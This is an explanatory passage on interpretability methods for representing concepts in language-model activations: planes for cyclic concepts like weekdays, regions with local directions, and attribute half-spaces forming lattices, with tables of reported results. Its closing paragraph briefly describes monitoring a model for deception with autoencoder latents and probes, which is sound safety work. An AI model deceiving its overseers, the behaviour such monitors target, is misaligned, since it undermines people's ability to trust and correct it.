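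Treating the days as separate concepts then leads to errors. The sum of the Monday and Wednesday vectors is 1.25 times the Tuesday vector. If a model added the two vectors for a text about both days, the sparsest description of the sum would be Tuesday alone, which the text never mentions.

Steering with difference vectors fails too. Adding Tuesday − Monday to the Monday vector gives Tuesday, but adding it to the Thursday vector gives a point that is still closest to Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation.

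The days of the week are better described by a plane. A researcher projects the activation onto it and reads the day from the angle. This gives up a separate axis for each day, and the plane's two axes have no individual meaning, because any other pair in the plane would describe the angle equally well. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* lists cyclic concepts like the months among the cases that its theory, which relies on single directions, may not cover.

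Finding such a plane is harder than finding a direction, because a researcher has to know which concepts belong together. A sparse autoencoder may spread the circle over many latents, with no information in the dictionary about which latents are related.

### Regions and local directions

Another option is to describe where an activation lies instead of how far it extends along each direction. One motivation comes from DINOv2, an image model whose activations have 768 dimensions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on these activations. The directions overlapped more than random directions would, and some pairs were nearly opposite.

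Fel and colleagues suggest that a concept corresponds to closeness to a landmark, such as a typical rabbit, rather than distance along an unlimited direction. In support, they note that each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, so its output can't lie outside the region those vectors enclose. The model then adds the outputs of several heads, which might place an activation near "rabbit" among the animals and near "brown" among the colours. They present this as a working hypothesis about vision models.

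For language models, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and describe an activation as

activation = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the centroid of its region, the columns of W are ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and z contains ten coordinates. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and from Llama-3.1-8B, learning the regions and their directions together without labels.

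With 8,000 regions, this gives 88,000 vectors, far more than the number of dimensions. But an activation usually belongs to only one or a few regions. Inside a region, ten linearly independent directions form a basis of a small local subspace. The method determines that subspace but not its axes, because rotating the axes within the subspace gives the same fit.

One region in Llama covered film and fiction genres. Its centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and the local directions separated fantasy, television and detective stories. Larger themes spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

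The team compared the method with sparse autoencoders on tasks that require finding where a model stores a variable. They changed only the selected part of the activation and measured how accurately this changed the model's answer. The last column shows results for DAS, which learns a subspace from labelled examples. All values are percentages.

| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
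|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, position of a multiple-choice answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

In Gemma, the centroids alone were enough for the geographical variables, but without the local directions, accuracy on the multiple-choice variable fell from 80% to 39%. Knowing the region can thus be enough for a broad property of a word, but not for a detail that varies within the region.

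To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a centroid. This usually worked better than adding an autoencoder direction, and the median score in Gemma was about twice as high. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better still. Each unsupervised method had to produce concepts it had found itself, so some of the gap between these methods may reflect easier concepts.

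They also report that, with each part weighted by its length, 96% of a typical region-based description was interpretable, compared with 29% for autoencoders. This comparison is not quite fair, because the region-based description has only two parts and the two methods were judged differently. Human annotators judged the local part by comparing similar examples, while a language model judged whether the existing description of each autoencoder latent matched the text.

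The main drawback of using regions is that coordinates in different regions refer to different axes. A researcher therefore can't use them to compare the formality of two texts that lie in different regions.

### Concepts as combinations of attributes

The Lattice Representation Hypothesis assigns directions to attributes instead of concepts. An attribute such as "can fly" has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an activation v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. These activations form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. For example, "bird of prey" could be the intersection of the half-spaces for "can fly" and "can hunt".

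This definition handles hierarchies well. A narrower concept has all the attributes of the broader one and at least one more, so its region lies inside the broader region. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a broadest common subconcept and a narrowest common superconcept. Because the definition represents concepts as regions instead of vectors, it doesn't require them to be linearly independent.

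Linear independence matters for the attributes because, if their directions are independent, one shift of the origin can set all the thresholds to zero. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* calls this the canonical form. Suppose "can fly" has direction (1, 0), "can hunt" has direction (0.6, 0.8), and both thresholds are 2. Moving the origin to (2, 1) sets both to zero. If we add "can swim" with direction (0, 1) and a threshold of 3, no origin works for all three, because the first two attributes require it to be at (2, 1).

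Independent directions also give every combination of attributes its own region, including combinations that make no sense. For example, "eats grasses" implies "eats plants", but some points will always count as eating grasses and not plants, because one half-space can lie inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. The model may never produce activations at those points, but the geometry doesn't rule them out. Relations between attributes therefore remain a problem in this framework, although relations between concepts no longer are.

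The paper tested the idea on five parts of WordNet, with 60 to 184 attributes each. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The attribute directions were linear discriminants, and each threshold was halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute. To infer hierarchies, the method checked whether one concept scored high on the attributes that were strong in another. The table compares its F1 scores (in per cent) for Llama-3.1-8B with those of a simpler method based on centroids.

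| Domain | Attributes, discriminant | Attributes, centroids | Hierarchy, discriminant | Hierarchy, centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored between 45% and 50% on attributes. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, except that in Mistral the discriminants did worse than centroids at inferring the plant hierarchy (57.1% versus 60.5%). Physical domains were easier than abstract ones, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

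These scores show that many attributes are roughly linear, but they are weaker evidence for exact regions because a sizeable share of the answers were wrong. Closely related objects also share most of their attributes, so if some dog breeds are in the training set and others are in the test set, a direction that detects dogs can score well on "has fur".

The evidence for combining concepts is less clear. The method for finding common subconcepts and superconcepts ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than simpler methods did. But it finds the common subconcept of two concepts by taking the lower of their scores on each attribute. That keeps only the attributes they share, which by the paper's definition describes the common *superconcept*. In one example, the terms for the common subconcept of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra.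 The ranking may therefore reflect similarity more than logical combination.

### Choosing a description

The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to do.

| Task | Suitable description | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Measure separate amounts of a few clearly distinct concepts | Independent concept vectors with dual vectors | The amounts change when the list of concepts changes |
| Detect one known concept reliably | A probe trained on varied labelled examples | It says nothing about other concepts |
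| Discover concepts that nobody has listed | A sparse autoencoder | Latents depend on training and can miss cases |
| Track a cyclic concept or one with several values | A subspace | No separate amount for each value |
| Explore topics, or steer towards one without labels | Regions with local directions | Coordinates are not comparable between regions |
| Classify things by yes-or-no attributes and infer categories | Half-spaces | No graded amounts, and attributes can still conflict |

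A project can combine these methods. For example, someone who wants to monitor a model for deception could search an autoencoder's latents for kinds of deception they hadn't thought of, collect labelled examples of each kind, and train a probe on all of them. Because the autoencoder is used only to help find examples, a latent that misses some cases matters less than it would if the latent were the detector.
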